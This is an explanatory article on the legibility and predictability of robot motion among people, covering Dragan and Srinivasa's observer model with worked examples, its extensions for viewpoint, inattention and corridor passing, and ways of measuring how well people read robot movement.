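# Legibility and predictability of robots and other embodied AI among people

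## What do legibility and predictability mean for a machine that moves among people?

Legibility and predictability are properties of a robot's movement, and both depend on someone watching. For example, a robot arm and a person might make tea orders together at a counter. The arm will fetch one of two cups that stand side by side, and the person must leave that cup alone and gather the ingredients that go with it. Nobody has told her which cup the arm will fetch, so she has to work it out from the way the arm starts to move.

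Suppose the robot arm takes the shortest route to the right-hand cup. Early in the reach, its path would suit the left-hand cup almost as well, so a person watching can tell little about its target until late. If the hand instead swings out to the right and then curves back in, the route is longer and looks slightly odd, but the person can tell within a moment which cup it is reaching for.

The curved reach is more legible, and the straight reach is more predictable. Legibility is how quickly and correctly an observer who does not know the machine's intent can infer it from the machine's movement. Predictability is how closely the machine's behaviour matches what an observer would expect if they already knew its intent, so the observer starts with the goal and reasons to the movement. An observer is anyone who watches the machine and draws conclusions about it. Intent is whatever the observer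 is trying to infer, such as the cup a robot is reaching for, its destination, or the side on which it will pass in a corridor. The word does not imply that the machine has a mind.

Robotics papers tended to treat legibility as a result of predictable movement until *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) gave the two terms separate mathematical definitions. Predictable movement is legible when there is only one cup to reach for, or when the cups stand far apart, because the expected movement then fits a single goal. It stops being legible when the same movement would also fit a second goal, as often happens on a cluttered table. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) compares the difference to handwriting. People write a diary in their usual scrawl, as their friends would expect, but write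 more carefully when somebody else has to read the page.

A movement can also lack both properties. Most robots use functional motion, which is planned only to reach the goal and avoid collisions. For an arm with many joints, a common method is to try random poses and link the collision-free ones into a path. The arm reaches the right cup, but it may twist on the way and appear to head for the wrong one. Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015), in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, ran the tea task with four cups and all three styles of movement. Snapshots from the same moment of each reach show a participant leaning back and waiting during the functional motion, still waiting during the straight reach, and already at work during the curved one. Participants tended to think the robot was searching the space during the functional motion, or even trying to deceive them. The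 researchers had picked the least legible of several functional paths for the test, so the snapshots show a bad case of functional motion rather than a typical one.

Which property matters depends on what the person knows. If someone had told the tea-maker which cup was next, the curve would have been a pointless detour for her, and the straight reach would have been more comfortable to stand beside. A clear goal also doesn't guarantee a movement that people expect. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* that an arm can make its target obvious and then jerk, or replan halfway.

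### Why avoiding contact is not enough

For years, mobile robots worked among people without being designed to be legible or predictable. In 1997 and 1998, two museum guides, RHINO in Bonn and MINERVA in Washington, steered among visitors and served thousands of requests for tours. Their navigation software treated visitors as obstacles that do not react. This was enough to avoid collisions, and many later systems copied the approach. But people do react to robots, and in *Core Challenges of Social Robot Navigation*, Mavrogiannis, Baldini and colleagues (2021) trace two well-known failures to software that doesn't account for this.

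A robot and a person can fall into a "reciprocal dance", which most people know from meeting a stranger in a narrow corridor. The robot fails to predict where the person is going and moves in a way that surprises her. She reacts in a way its software did not predict either, and the two sway from side to side, without touching, until one gets past.

The other failure came from trying to make robots more cautious. Engineers had robots predict where each person might walk and allow for error in the prediction. The error grows the further ahead the robot predicts. In a crowd, the areas where people might be quickly grow to cover the whole floor, so the software finds no safe path and the robot stops. Researchers call this the freezing robot problem. One practical remedy is to have the robot plan its path on the assumption that people will make room for it, as they do for each other. People can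 only do this if they can tell where the robot is going.

The same problem arises when a person and a robot work within reach of each other. According to Pagliarani and colleagues, robots that only avoid contact may stop or back away so often that people cannot work with them. They describe an assistive arm that carries a cup correctly but does not show whether it will hand the cup over or set it down. A person who guesses wrong might reach too early or not reach at all. Such ambiguity can cause accidents as well as delays, because people may put a hand in the wrong place or enter the robot's workspace at the wrong time.

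Engineers have to establish a robot's readability and its safety separately. A robot that does exactly what everyone expects may still injure someone, and one with a soft, light arm that cannot hit hard may still be baffling to work beside.

### Who is watching, and what they know

The tea-maker is an unusually well-informed observer. She knows that the arm will take a cup, and she can see all the cups. The only thing she doesn't know is which one it will take. Some people near a robot know more than she does, and others know much less.

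A direct user has often given the command. Someone who asks a home robot for the blue mug already knows the robot's intent and cares mainly that it fetches the mug in the way she expects. A co-worker knows which jobs the robot does on his shift but not which one comes next, so he benefits most directly from legibility. A bystander, such as a hospital visitor or a pedestrian, just happens to be there and may not know what the machine is for, let alone what its options are.

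The standard definition of legibility assumes that the observer's list of possible goals includes the robot's true one, but it may not. *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a robot office assistant. A floor manager thinks that the robot is probably fetching either coffee or mail. When it takes a route from which it can no longer reach the mail, the standard definition implies that it must be fetching coffee. But it might be going to empty a waste bin in the same direction, or have an errand the manager has never heard of, or have broken down. The paper therefore adds a hypothesis to the robot's model of the observer, roughly "I do not know what this thing is doing", which becomes more probable whenever the behaviour fits none of the others. With that hypothesis included, a little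 clutter in the room can make a previously legible movement illegible, because the observer has more possible explanations for the same route.

*Peek into the 'White-Box'* (2025), a field study of passers-by and an urban robot, found that for much of the deployment most people walked past without noticing the robot. Most of those who did notice it stared as they went by and did not slow down. A robot's movement cannot inform someone who is looking elsewhere, so legible movement can at best be part of what protects the public. People also help one another interpret robots. In *Playing the robot's advocate* (2025), a study of robots in public settings, bystanders helped to make sense of a robot's behaviour in side conversations that left the robot out, although its designers had not built the interaction for them.

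### Transparency, explainability and explicability

Several neighbouring words cause confusion, partly because different research communities use the same word for different things.

Explicability comes from research on automated planning, in which a program chooses a sequence of actions, such as a round of office errands. *Explicability?* (Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2018) defines it as how close a plan comes to what the observer expects, given a known goal. This is nearly what Dragan and Srinivasa mean by predictability. Planning researchers use "predictability" more narrowly, for whether the observer can tell which of several possible continuations will follow. If two equally short corridors lead to the printer, either choice is explicable, but the observer can't tell which one the robot will take until it turns.

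In the planning literature, "transparency" is sometimes another name for legibility. In general use it is much broader and covers anything that lets people see how a system works, what state it is in or where its limits lie. Explainability is the ability to give reasons for what a system did, usually in words or pictures and often afterwards. A legible movement comes with no separate explanation, and it is useful only if the observer understands it before the movement ends.

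### The machines in question

For a long time, researchers usually studied a laboratory robot arm with a volunteer beside it. By late 2026, both the machines and the people around them are more varied.

Driverless taxis are the furthest along. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, opened its service to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September 2026, bringing it to 14 cities, as Compton (2026) reports in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. In California alone it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides that month, or about 51,000 a day, according to the state regulator's data in Hubbard's *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026). Nearly everyone who has to anticipate these cars is a bystander who didn't order the ride, such as a cyclist in the next lane.

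Small delivery robots put the same demand on pedestrians. *Living Streets calls for ban on delivery robots as trials spread* (Business Matters, 2026) reports that trials have spread to London, Stockton-on-Tees and Nottingham, and that the walking charity Living Streets wants the robots banned from British pavements. A common complaint, McClure writes in *The biggest issues with delivery robots are exactly what you'd think* (2026), is that they "just don't understand the rules of the road (or sidewalk)". Pedestrians rely on such rules to guess what others will do.

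Humanoids are still too few to justify the attention they attract. Agility Robotics, whose two-legged Digit works in warehouses, listed on the Nasdaq exchange in November 2026 with nine committed facilities but only one customer-confirmed deployment, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026). The same article cites an estimate by Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, that about 20,000 humanoids were in place worldwide in 2025 but only a few thousand were really working. Much of the recent growth is in service roles at theme parks, shops and other public venues, according to figures from Counterpoint Research on the trade site HumanoidMegaHub. A theme park cannot prepare its visitors for a robot the way a warehouse can train its staff to work around one.

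Humanoid robots may move into homes next. The company 1X plans to put its NEO humanoid into American homes at the end of 2026, for $20,000 or $499 a month, and human operators will control it at first because it cannot yet work fully on its own (Mielnik, 2026, *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*). Someone sharing a kitchen with it may therefore be interpreting movements controlled by software at one moment and by a remote operator they may not know at the next. Figure, a Californian rival, says that its robots completed 56% of household-task trials in 30 homes that were new to them (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*). A robot that fails at close to half of its tasks will often stop, retry or change course, which is when people find it hardest to predict what it will do next.

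Designers of all these machines already try to keep them from hitting people. It is an open question whether designers should also optimise for how easily people can anticipate a machine, giving this its own weight beside safety and speed, or whether careful safety engineering will make the machine easy to anticipate anyway. Pagliarani and colleagues think it should be a separate goal, and want developers to show evidence that a machine's behaviour is intelligible as well as safe. The example of the two cups gives their view some support, since the straight reach is safe, smooth and efficient but leaves the tea-maker guessing which cup is next. However, the curve that would help her takes a longer route, and it does not help anyone who already knows which cup is next or is not looking at the arm.

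## How does a robot work out a movement that shows where it is going?

A robot can find the curved reach by itself if its planning software contains an observer model, a mathematical model of how a person interprets the robot's movements. The planner uses this model to estimate where someone watching would think the robot is going at each moment, and looks for a movement that makes the right destination clear early. Dragan and colleagues published the model in March 2013 to grade movements. In *Generating Legible Motion*, published three months later, Dragan and Srinivasa used it to produce movements.

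### From a movement to a belief about its goal

People tend to see movement as directed at a goal, and they expect whoever is moving to pursue the goal efficiently. Psychologists call this the principle of rational action. Infants show surprise when an action makes no sense for its apparent goal, and people apply the same expectation to robots. Dragan and Srinivasa express this expectation mathematically with a cost, $C$, which is higher for less efficient movements. The cost could be the length of the path, but their examples use half the squared speed, summed over the movement, which favours smooth motion straight to the goal.

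If people thought only the cheapest movement possible, the slightest wobble would baffle them. The model therefore allows any movement, but makes it exponentially less probable as its cost rises. For a trajectory $\xi$ (a path together with its timing) that ends at a goal $G$:

$$P(\xi \mid G) \propto e^{-C(\xi)}$$

An observer who knows the goal expects the movement that maximises this probability, which is the cheapest one. That is the predictable movement.

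The tea-maker has seen the hand move from its start, $S$, to its present position, $Q$, and must infer which cup is its goal. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, her belief in each goal should be proportional to how probable the movement so far would be if the hand had that goal, multiplied by how likely the goal seemed beforehand.

To work out the first of these exactly, the robot would have to add up the probabilities of every route to the goal that begins with the observed movement, then divide by the total for every route to that goal. This is hard to compute, so Dragan and Srinivasa use an approximation called Laplace's method, which puts the cheapest route in place of each total. The belief then becomes:

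$$P(G \mid \xi_{S\to Q}) \propto e^{-[\,C(\xi_{S\to Q}) + V_G(Q) - V_G(S)\,]}\;P(G)$$

Here $V_G(Q)$ is the cost of the lowest-cost way to reach $G$ from $Q$, and $P(G)$ is the observer's belief that $G$ is the goal before the robot moves. The bracket adds the cost so far to the lowest cost of finishing, then subtracts the lowest cost of the whole trip. The result is the extra cost the robot would have taken on if $G$ were its real goal. The higher this extra cost is for a cup, the less the observer believes the robot is reaching for that cup.

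### A worked example

Suppose the robot's hand starts at (0, 0), with cup A at (−3, 4) and cup B at (3, 4), so each cup is five units away. The robot is reaching for B. Paths are scored by length, with shorter ones scoring better, and the observer initially considers both cups equally likely targets.

If the hand moves one unit straight towards B, it arrives at (0.6, 0.8). B is now 4 units away, so a robot heading for B has wasted no distance. A is 4.82 units away, so a robot heading for A would have wasted 1 + 4.82 − 5, or 0.82. The belief in B is $1/(1+e^{-0.82})$, about 0.69.

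If the hand instead moves one unit sideways to (1, 0), B is 4.47 units away and A is 5.66. The move adds 0.47 units to the direct path to B and 1.66 to the direct path to A. The belief in B depends on the difference between these detours, which has grown to 1.18, so it rises to about 0.77. If the hand then goes straight to B, the whole path is 5.47 units long, about 9% longer than the direct one.

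The detour's advantage doesn't last. After two units of travel, the belief in B is 0.88 on the detour and 0.86 on the straight path. After three units, the straight path is slightly ahead, at 0.96 against 0.95.

The two paths come from two different searches. A planner for predictable movement maximises P(movement given goal), and the detour is only 62% as probable as the straight path given B ($e^{-0.47}$). A planner for legible movement maximises P(goal given movement), which is higher for the detour in the first moments. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026) gives a corridor as a case where the two searches agree, because an efficient movement towards one end would be very unlikely if the robot were going to the other.

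### Scoring and improving a whole movement

A single moment isn't enough to judge a movement by. The legibility score averages the belief in the true goal, $G^*$, over the movement's whole duration, $T$:

$$\text{Legibility}(\xi) = \frac{\int_0^T P(G^* \mid \xi_{S\to\xi(t)})\,f(t)\,dt}{\int_0^T f(t)\,dt}, \qquad f(t) = T - t$$

The weight $f(t)$ is largest at the start and falls to zero at the end, because a correct guess is more useful when the person still has time to act on it. For a hand moving at constant speed, the straight path in the example scores about 0.77 and the detour about 0.81.

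Dragan and Srinivasa use gradient ascent to find a better path than either. The planner stores the movement as a sequence of points and starts from the most predictable version. It calculates which small shift of each point would raise the score fastest, moves the points slightly in those directions, and spreads each change along the path to keep it smooth. It repeats this, sometimes thousands of times. When there are two possible goals, the path gradually bulges away from the one the robot is not heading for.

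Animators have long used exaggeration too, and it is one of the twelve principles of animation associated with Disney. In her doctoral thesis, *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, Dragan stresses that the robot's exaggeration emerged from the mathematics. Nobody wrote it into the planner.

The robot has to exaggerate its swing more when the goals are closer together or when the reach is shorter. With three objects in a row, the direct path to the middle one is the most legible, since a swing to either side would suggest that the robot was reaching for a neighbouring object. When there is an obstacle on the table, the optimised path passes much closer to it than people would expect, because that is where the two goals are easiest to tell apart. A designer who adds legibility to a planner therefore still needs a separate safety margin.

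Gradient ascent can also stop at a path that no small change would improve but that may not be the best path overall, and a different starting path can lead to a different answer. With the squared-speed cost, $V_G$ has a ready formula, and the planner can optimise the movement of a seven-joint arm in real time. Planning is slower once the cost includes obstacles, because the planner has to approximate $V_G$ for every candidate goal, which is much harder for a robot with many joints.

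### Why unlimited exaggeration confuses people

In the example, if the hand went ten units sideways before turning back, the model's observer would be 99.6% sure that it was heading for cup B, but the whole path would be 3.6 times as long as the direct one. A real tea-maker would probably think the arm had broken down.

The mistake arises when the formula scales its beliefs about the goals to add up to one. The cost of the movement so far is the same whichever cup the robot wants, so it cancels out, and the formula doesn't penalize a movement that makes no sense for any cup. Dragan and Srinivasa prove that in a two-goal scene with their squared-speed cost, the score keeps rising as the path bulges further out, so a planner that keeps raising the score can make the movement arbitrarily unpredictable.

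Dragan and Srinivasa's remedy is to cap the cost of the movement, $C(\xi) \le \beta$. They call the movements under the cap a trust region, because they trust the observer model for these movements. The planner improves legibility freely until the path reaches the cap, then makes only changes that keep the cost within it. The robot can therefore depart from what people expect, but only up to a fixed amount. The cap keeps the planner away from movements that the model gets wrong but, as Dragan and Srinivasa acknowledge, doesn't correct the model. Sreedharan and colleagues later addressed the fault more directly by adding the hypothesis that the robot may be doing something the observer hasn't thought of.

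### What the first experiments found

The first experiment tested whether the two properties conflict for human observers. Dragan and colleagues recruited 432 people online and showed them slowed-down videos. In each video, a dot, a two-armed mobile robot called HERB, or a person reached for one of two objects that were close together. The person's head was cropped out so that viewers could not follow the eyes. Each of the three made the reach in two versions, one more predictable and one more legible according to the formulas.

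One group of participants knew the goal. They imagined the movement they expected, drew it, watched the video, and rated from 1 to 7 how well the movement in the video matched what they expected. Another group did not know the goal and stopped the video as soon as they thought they could identify it. They scored zero if they were wrong, and if they were right, they scored more for answering earlier.

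Both results went in the predicted direction. The predictable movements matched expectations better, by 0.8 points on average, and the legible movements scored 6.75 points, against 5.73 for the predictable ones. Random guessing would have scored about 2.5. Both effects were small, with the choice of movement accounting for about 2% of the variation in each measure.

The difference in predictability did not hold for HERB, whose supposedly legible reach matched people's expectations at least as well as its direct one. (For the human figure, the paper prints a p-value of 0.28, which is not significant, but Dragan and Srinivasa treat the result as a confirmation. A zero may be missing from the printed value.) To find out why HERB was different, the researchers asked five more people without technical backgrounds how they thought it would reach, and each imagined a different movement. One thought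 its hand was so big that it would have to come in from the side to avoid knocking over the other object. Another expected it to move one joint at a time. A third thought it would push against the other object as a prop. People can easily guess that a dot will move in a straight line, but they have much less idea of what is efficient for an unfamiliar machine.

In a second experiment, Dragan and Srinivasa tested the trust region using only the dot. They made seven movements, one fully predictable and the others with caps of 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320, and showed each to a different group in a 28-second video. They recruited 320 people and kept 297 usable answers. The effect was much larger than in the first experiment, and the size of the cap accounted for about a fifth of the variation in scores. Every movement with a cap of 20 or more was significantly more legible than the predictable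 one, and the score peaked at 40.

The researchers had also predicted that legibility would fall again once the exaggeration became extreme, but it levelled off. Individual answers showed that people watching the most exaggerated movement tended to guess almost at once or wait until the end, so the scoring revealed little about the middle of the movement. The researchers then showed 90 people the first half of a movement and asked them to guess the goal, rate their confidence, and say how strongly they believed the robot was going to neither goal. People were more confident at a cap of 40 than at 320, and their belief in "neither" was clearly lower.

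The case for a cap therefore rests partly on a follow-up that the researchers designed after the main test had failed to show the decline. There is still good evidence that a planner should stop somewhere, because the main test found no benefit from the longer paths beyond 40. That figure is tied to one simple scene and one cost function, and Dragan and Srinivasa listed choosing the cap for a new situation as an open problem.

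### Allowing for where the observer stands

The original model assumes that the observer knows exactly where the robot's hand is in three dimensions. Somebody sitting across the table can see the hand swing to the right, but somebody sitting beside the robot may hardly notice it, because the hand is moving mostly towards or away from them.

Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization*, account for the observer's viewpoint by projecting the movement onto a flat picture of the scene as the observer sees it and calculating the cost in that picture. The rest of the method stays the same. From a low side view, the further of two bottles appears higher in the picture, so the planner exaggerates the movement upwards instead of sideways. This makes the movement clearer to that observer but less clear to one who sees the whole scene, which is awkward for a robot with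 people on several sides.

They also allow for objects that hide the robot. While the hand is out of sight, the model's observer estimates its position from where it disappeared and how long ago. Exaggerating the movement there achieves nothing, so the planner takes a nearly straight path behind the obstacle and exaggerates only where the hand is visible.

Online tests supported both changes. In the test of hidden movement, with 94 usable answers, a dot moved behind a screen that had a small window. People were better at judging the dot's goal when the planner sent it past the window than when the planner ignored the screen. In the side-view test, with 196 answers, the adapted movement was also more legible overall, but late in the movement the dot had to come down again to reach its goal, and several people thought it had changed its mind.

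The last test used a simulated robot arm, seen from the side or at an angle. When the planner did not account for the viewpoint, only 20% of guesses were right. Adapting the movement to the viewpoint raised this to 44%, though most guesses were still wrong. Nikolaidis and colleagues conclude that the arm alone may not be enough from some viewpoints, and suggest moving the robot's head and torso as well.

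### Allowing for inattention

A person can have a clear view and still pay little attention. Goyal and colleagues represent this with a parameter, $\lambda$, which divides every cost in the observer's reasoning:

$$P(G \mid \xi) = \frac{e^{-C(\xi,G)/\lambda}}{\sum_{G'} e^{-C(\xi,G')/\lambda}}$$

Here $C(\xi,G)$ is the cost the observer attributes to the movement if $G$ is the goal, and the sum runs over all possible goals. When $\lambda$ is close to zero, the observer is certain that the robot is heading for the goal with the lowest cost. When $\lambda$ is very large, all goals look equally likely whatever the robot does.

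The two-cup example used a $\lambda$ of 1. With a $\lambda$ of 3, the belief in B after the first unit falls from 0.69 to 0.57 for the straight path and from 0.77 to 0.60 for the detour. The detour is still the better signal, but its lead shrinks from about seven percentage points to three. A robot would need a larger detour to make the same impression on a distracted person, and it would have to be able to tell that the person was distracted. Goyal and colleagues leave adjusting $\lambda$ automatically to future work.

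### Showing which side the robot will pass on

These methods treat intent as a destination, which works for reaching across a table. But two people who meet in a corridor need to know which side each will pass on, and they seldom care where the other is going.

Destination-based legibility can be useless in a corridor. If the possible goals are the corridor's two ends, a robot walking straight down the middle makes its destination clear but may be heading straight at somebody. Goyal and colleagues therefore place two artificial goals at the far end, one to the left and one to the right. The belief formula stays the same, but the movement that scores best under it now shifts early towards one side.

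In the simplest version, the robot picks a side in advance and keeps to it. An adaptive version also applies the formula in reverse, using the person's movement to infer which side she is likely to choose, and signals that it will take the other. The planner has to react quickly, so instead of refining one long path, it evaluates 250 candidate movements for the next three seconds, twenty times a second. It balances legibility against safety and progress, and gives more weight to the earliest steps.

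*Social Momentum* (2018) avoids artificial goals by treating the robot and the person as a pair. Its planner estimates how the people nearby intend to avoid one another, then chooses an action that reinforces what they already expect. Goyal and colleagues describe how angular momentum, a measure of rotation, captures the way people pass each other. Two people passing in a corridor briefly turn around each other, clockwise if they pass on one side and anticlockwise if they pass on the other, so the sign of the angular momentum gives the side.

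The size of the angular momentum shows how clearly two walkers have settled on which side to pass each other. It is proportional to their closing speed multiplied by the gap by which they would miss each other if neither turned. On a collision course the gap is zero, so the angular momentum is also zero, and neither has yet signalled a side. If the person drifts slightly to her right, a small rotation appears, and the planner rewards robot movements that make it larger, amplifying the choice she has begun to make.

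In simulations, *Social Momentum* produced paths that wound around one another in simpler patterns than those from common collision-avoidance methods. A user study suggested that observers find these simpler patterns easier to interpret. In hallway trials, Goyal and colleagues found that people walked more smoothly beside robots that signalled which side they would pass on than beside one that signalled its destination.

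### Where the assumptions can fail

The method fails if the observer hasn't thought of the robot's real goal. The floor manager, for example, expects the robot to bring coffee or mail when it is going to empty a bin. What people think a robot can do affects which goals they consider. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest representing this through $P(G)$, how likely the observer thinks each goal is before the robot moves, but the robot would still have to find out what the observer believes.

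The method also assumes that the robot and the person share an idea of efficient movement, and the five answers about HERB show how easily this assumption fails. The robot can learn a person's expectations from movements that she demonstrates, although this is difficult for arms with many joints. Alternatively, people can get used to the robot. Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Familiarization to Robot Motion*, found that people become significantly better at predicting a robot after watching it, and that watching helps more when the robot's movement is more natural.

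Finally, the method assumes that somebody is watching from the start. The inattention parameter only partly relaxes this, since it describes a person who sees the whole movement but draws weak conclusions from it. Someone reading a phone sees nothing for several seconds and then looks up, so she misses the opening moments, which carry most of the weight in the score. If she looks up when the hand in the two-cup example has travelled three units, the detour is no clearer to her than the straight reach. The model of hidden movement describes her better, but to use it the robot would have to know when she is looking.

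## How are legibility and predictability measured?

A planner can give a movement a high legibility score even when the person watching can't tell what the robot will do, because the score comes from the robot's model of that person. Researchers can check the score by asking viewers to guess what a robot is about to do, or by recording what people do when they meet one. The results often conflict, and each method misses different things.

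### Scores from an observer model

The legibility score averages the model's belief in the true goal over a movement, giving the early moments more weight. For predictability, Pagliarani and colleagues use the average log-likelihood of the movement, given its goal:

$$M_{\text{pred}} = \frac{1}{N}\log p_H(\xi \mid G^*, s)$$

Here $N$ is the number of steps in the movement, $s$ is the situation, and $p_H$ is a model of what people expect. A higher value means the movement is closer to what people expect.

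The two scores can rank the same movements in opposite orders. In the two-cup example, the detour is 62% as probable as the straight reach, so its log-likelihood is 0.47 lower, or 0.047 lower per step if each movement has ten steps. The straight reach therefore scores higher on predictability, even though its legibility score is 0.77 and the detour's is 0.81.

Neither score suits a robot arm that a user partly steers, because the robot cannot plan a whole path when the user's commands keep changing. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) scores one action at a time. It divides the action's probability under the goal the robot has inferred by its probability under the most confusable rival goal, then takes the logarithm, so a negative score means that the action suits the rival better. In the two-cup example, the detour scores higher than the straight reach for the first unit of travel (1.18 versus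 0.82) but lower for the second (0.77 versus 1.02).

Researchers still use the 2013 legibility formula, as *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) does, but they make different assumptions about which motion people expect, so legibility scores from different papers are rarely comparable. Dragan and Srinivasa's examples assume that people expect the robot to minimize squared speed, while *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) assumes that they expect the shortest path. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) defines the "natural" path as the smooth one that a standard controller would follow from the robot's current position and velocity.

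A more serious problem is circularity. If developers report the same score that their planner maximises, they have shown that the optimisation worked but not that the model describes people. In Dragan and Srinivasa's model, HERB's direct reach scored 0.54 for predictability and its curved reach scored 0.42, but viewers did not find the direct reach any more predictable.

Pagliarani and colleagues suggest replacing the assumed cost with data. Researchers would collect movements that people would choose or endorse for a known goal, fit a probability distribution to them, and use it as $p_H$. They could then lower the probability of movements that make people step in and correct the robot. The distribution would still depend on whose movements researchers collected. Pagliarani and colleagues call these estimates proxies and want researchers to test them in conditions not used in the fitting.

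### Asking people to guess

The most direct test of legibility is to show people part of a robot's movement and ask where it is going. Dragan and Srinivasa let viewers stop the video when they felt sure, while other researchers cut the video at fixed points. In *Legibot* (2024), a study of a motion planner for service robots, 132 online participants watched the first three quarters of a robot's path in three segments. After each segment, they said which person they thought the robot was heading for.

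When viewers stop the video to guess the robot's goal, both their accuracy and their response time can be measured, and the two measures can rank motions differently. Suppose ten people watch each of two reaches. All ten identify the goal of the first reach after six seconds. For the second, seven answer correctly after two seconds and three answer wrongly. The first reach has higher accuracy, 100% against 70%, but the correct answers for the second come four seconds sooner.

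Dragan and Srinivasa's score combines accuracy and speed. If a right answer scores the number of seconds remaining and a wrong answer scores zero, the second reach scores 5.6 and the first scores 4. But a supervisor of staff who work beside a heavy arm might prefer the first reach, because three in ten people would have put their hands in the wrong place during the second.

The combined score also counts a wrong guess as permanent, although by the end the viewer can see which object the hand has reached. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore also estimated the chance of a correct guess at each moment, assuming that each viewer started at 50%, because there were two objects, and ended at 100%. The legible movements had the higher chance throughout. A test in which viewers stop the video can miss confusion in mid-movement, as the main trust-region experiment did. Researchers can avoid this by cutting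 the video at fixed points, and they can ask for a confidence rating at each cut. A confident wrong answer should then count against the movement, as it did in Dragan and Srinivasa's follow-up.

Researchers can also test predictability by multiple choice. In their work on familiarization, Dragan and Srinivasa asked 25 people to imagine how the robot HERB would reach for a bottle, then showed them three videos and asked which one matched. The three movements differed by at least 20 centimetres at the hand or elbow, because confusing two nearly identical paths would do no harm in practice.

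The participants also rated each movement on seven-point scales for how well it matched what they expected, how predictable it was, and how much it would surprise them. The combined ratings correlated at 0.73 with success in picking out HERB's real movement, so the two methods seem to measure much the same thing. Both may overestimate predictability, though, because people can recognise a movement that they could not have foreseen.

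### Ten scores tested on the same movements

Developers usually test a new planner by generating a movement that is ideal by the planner's own standard, showing it to viewers alongside one from an older method, and asking them to guess the goals. Wallkötter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022), in *A new approach to evaluating legibility*, point out that comparing ten frameworks in pairs would take 45 such experiments, each typically based on one movement between two fixed points. They instead designed a set of movements by hand, without using any of the frameworks. They measured how well people understood the movements and checked how closely each framework's scores agreed with people's understanding.

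The main test used videos of a real robot arm reaching for one of three coloured objects in eight ways, one of them deliberately confusing. Each movement was shown in four clips, which stopped at 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of its length. Each of 640 online participants watched the four clips of one movement, shortest first, and guessed the object after each. The share of correct guesses for each clip served as its human benchmark. A second test, with 102 participants, used a simulated arm, four cubes and only two movements. Both movements stopped halfway, and participants saw them from one of three angles.

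The ten scores came from six papers. In the main test, most had a rank correlation of about 0.5 with the human benchmark, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. One framework did much better, but people have to guess the goal to calculate its score, so using it takes as much work as running the observer test. Wallkötter and colleagues judged a score based on the hand's velocity to be the best of the others.

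The scores that tended to rank the clips backwards came from methods based on reinforcement learning, in which a robot learns by trial and error to maximise a reward. The reward included a penalty for distance travelled, to discourage needless detours. Longer clips are easier to understand but show more travel, and the penalty outweighed the part of the reward meant to capture legibility. In the simulated test, the 2013 score wrongly rated the straight movement as more legible. The viewing angle also affected people's guesses, but most of the scores ignored it.

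A correlation of 0.5 may overstate how well the formulas measure legibility. People guess better the more they see of almost any movement, so a score that rises with time will correlate with the accuracy of their guesses to some extent, even if it is poor at distinguishing a clear movement from an unclear one at the same stage. However, Wallkötter and colleagues did not tune any framework to the task, and tuning might have improved the results. Eight movements of one arm are also a small sample.

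A follow-up, *SLOT-V* (Wallkötter, Chetouani and Castellano, 2022), trained a neural network to act as the observer model. The network can learn from movements labelled with how often people chose each goal, which observer tests already produce. It also worked on new arrangements and numbers of objects. However, the labels in this experiment came from four existing formulas. The network imitated these formulas closely, but the experiment did not test whether it would match people any better than the formulas do.

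### Measuring people who have to act

Goyal and colleagues tracked how people walked, because a pedestrian in a corridor has to step one way or the other while the robot reacts to her, whereas someone watching a video risks nothing by guessing wrong and doesn't affect what the robot does. The study measured path irregularity, which is the amount of unnecessary turning per metre, and average acceleration over a whole trial, which is higher when a person keeps changing speed.

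They also measured how early each conflict was resolved. At every moment, they calculated how close the person and the robot would come if both kept their current speed and direction. The conflict-resolution time runs from the moment this predicted gap reaches 0.8 metres and no longer falls below it until the two are closest. If a person on a collision course steps well aside 1.5 seconds before she passes the robot and keeps to her new line, the conflict-resolution time is 1.5 seconds. A longer time means that the person and the robot resolved the conflict earlier.

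Goyal and colleagues measured how much of the avoidance the robot and the person each did. At each step, they compared what happened with what would have happened if the robot had kept its previous velocity, then did the same for the person. Each one's share is the fraction of the total reduction in conflict that was due to it, so a robot with a share of 0.2 did a fifth of the avoiding.

Conflict-resolution times and the robot's share of the avoidance differed significantly between five ways of controlling the robot, but questionnaire answers did not. In the questionnaire, participants rated how quickly and accurately they could tell where the robot was going. Goyal and colleagues added the time and avoidance measures after the questionnaire had shown no significant difference, so the finding needs confirmation in a study that specifies them in advance.

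Neither measure directly shows what the person understood. The predicted gap depends on both the robot and the person, so a robot that swerves early will produce a long conflict-resolution time even if the person is reading her phone and hasn't noticed the robot. With average acceleration, someone who creeps past a robot nervously may score as well as someone who walks past at ease.

With robot arms, researchers can count how often a person stops or corrects the robot (interventions) or pulls back from it (protective withdrawals). Intervention counts are hard to interpret because they also depend on how well the robot has performed so far. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people to supervise an arm that put coloured shapes into matching holes. Participants could push the arm onto a different course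 whenever they chose. The researchers programmed the arm so that, if nobody stepped in, it would get 75% of its 64 attempts right for half the participants and 25% for the other half.

People missed 2.8% of the better robot's mistakes and 11.3% of the worse one's, although Wang and colleagues had expected them to trust the better robot and let more of its mistakes pass. People also made unnecessary corrections in 9.8% of the better robot's sound attempts, against 2.0% for the worse one. The researchers suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard and give an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt. Two robots could therefore make the same movement and receive different numbers of corrections. A model of people's expectations that learned from corrections, as Pagliarani and colleagues propose, might register this difference in reputation as a difference in predictability.

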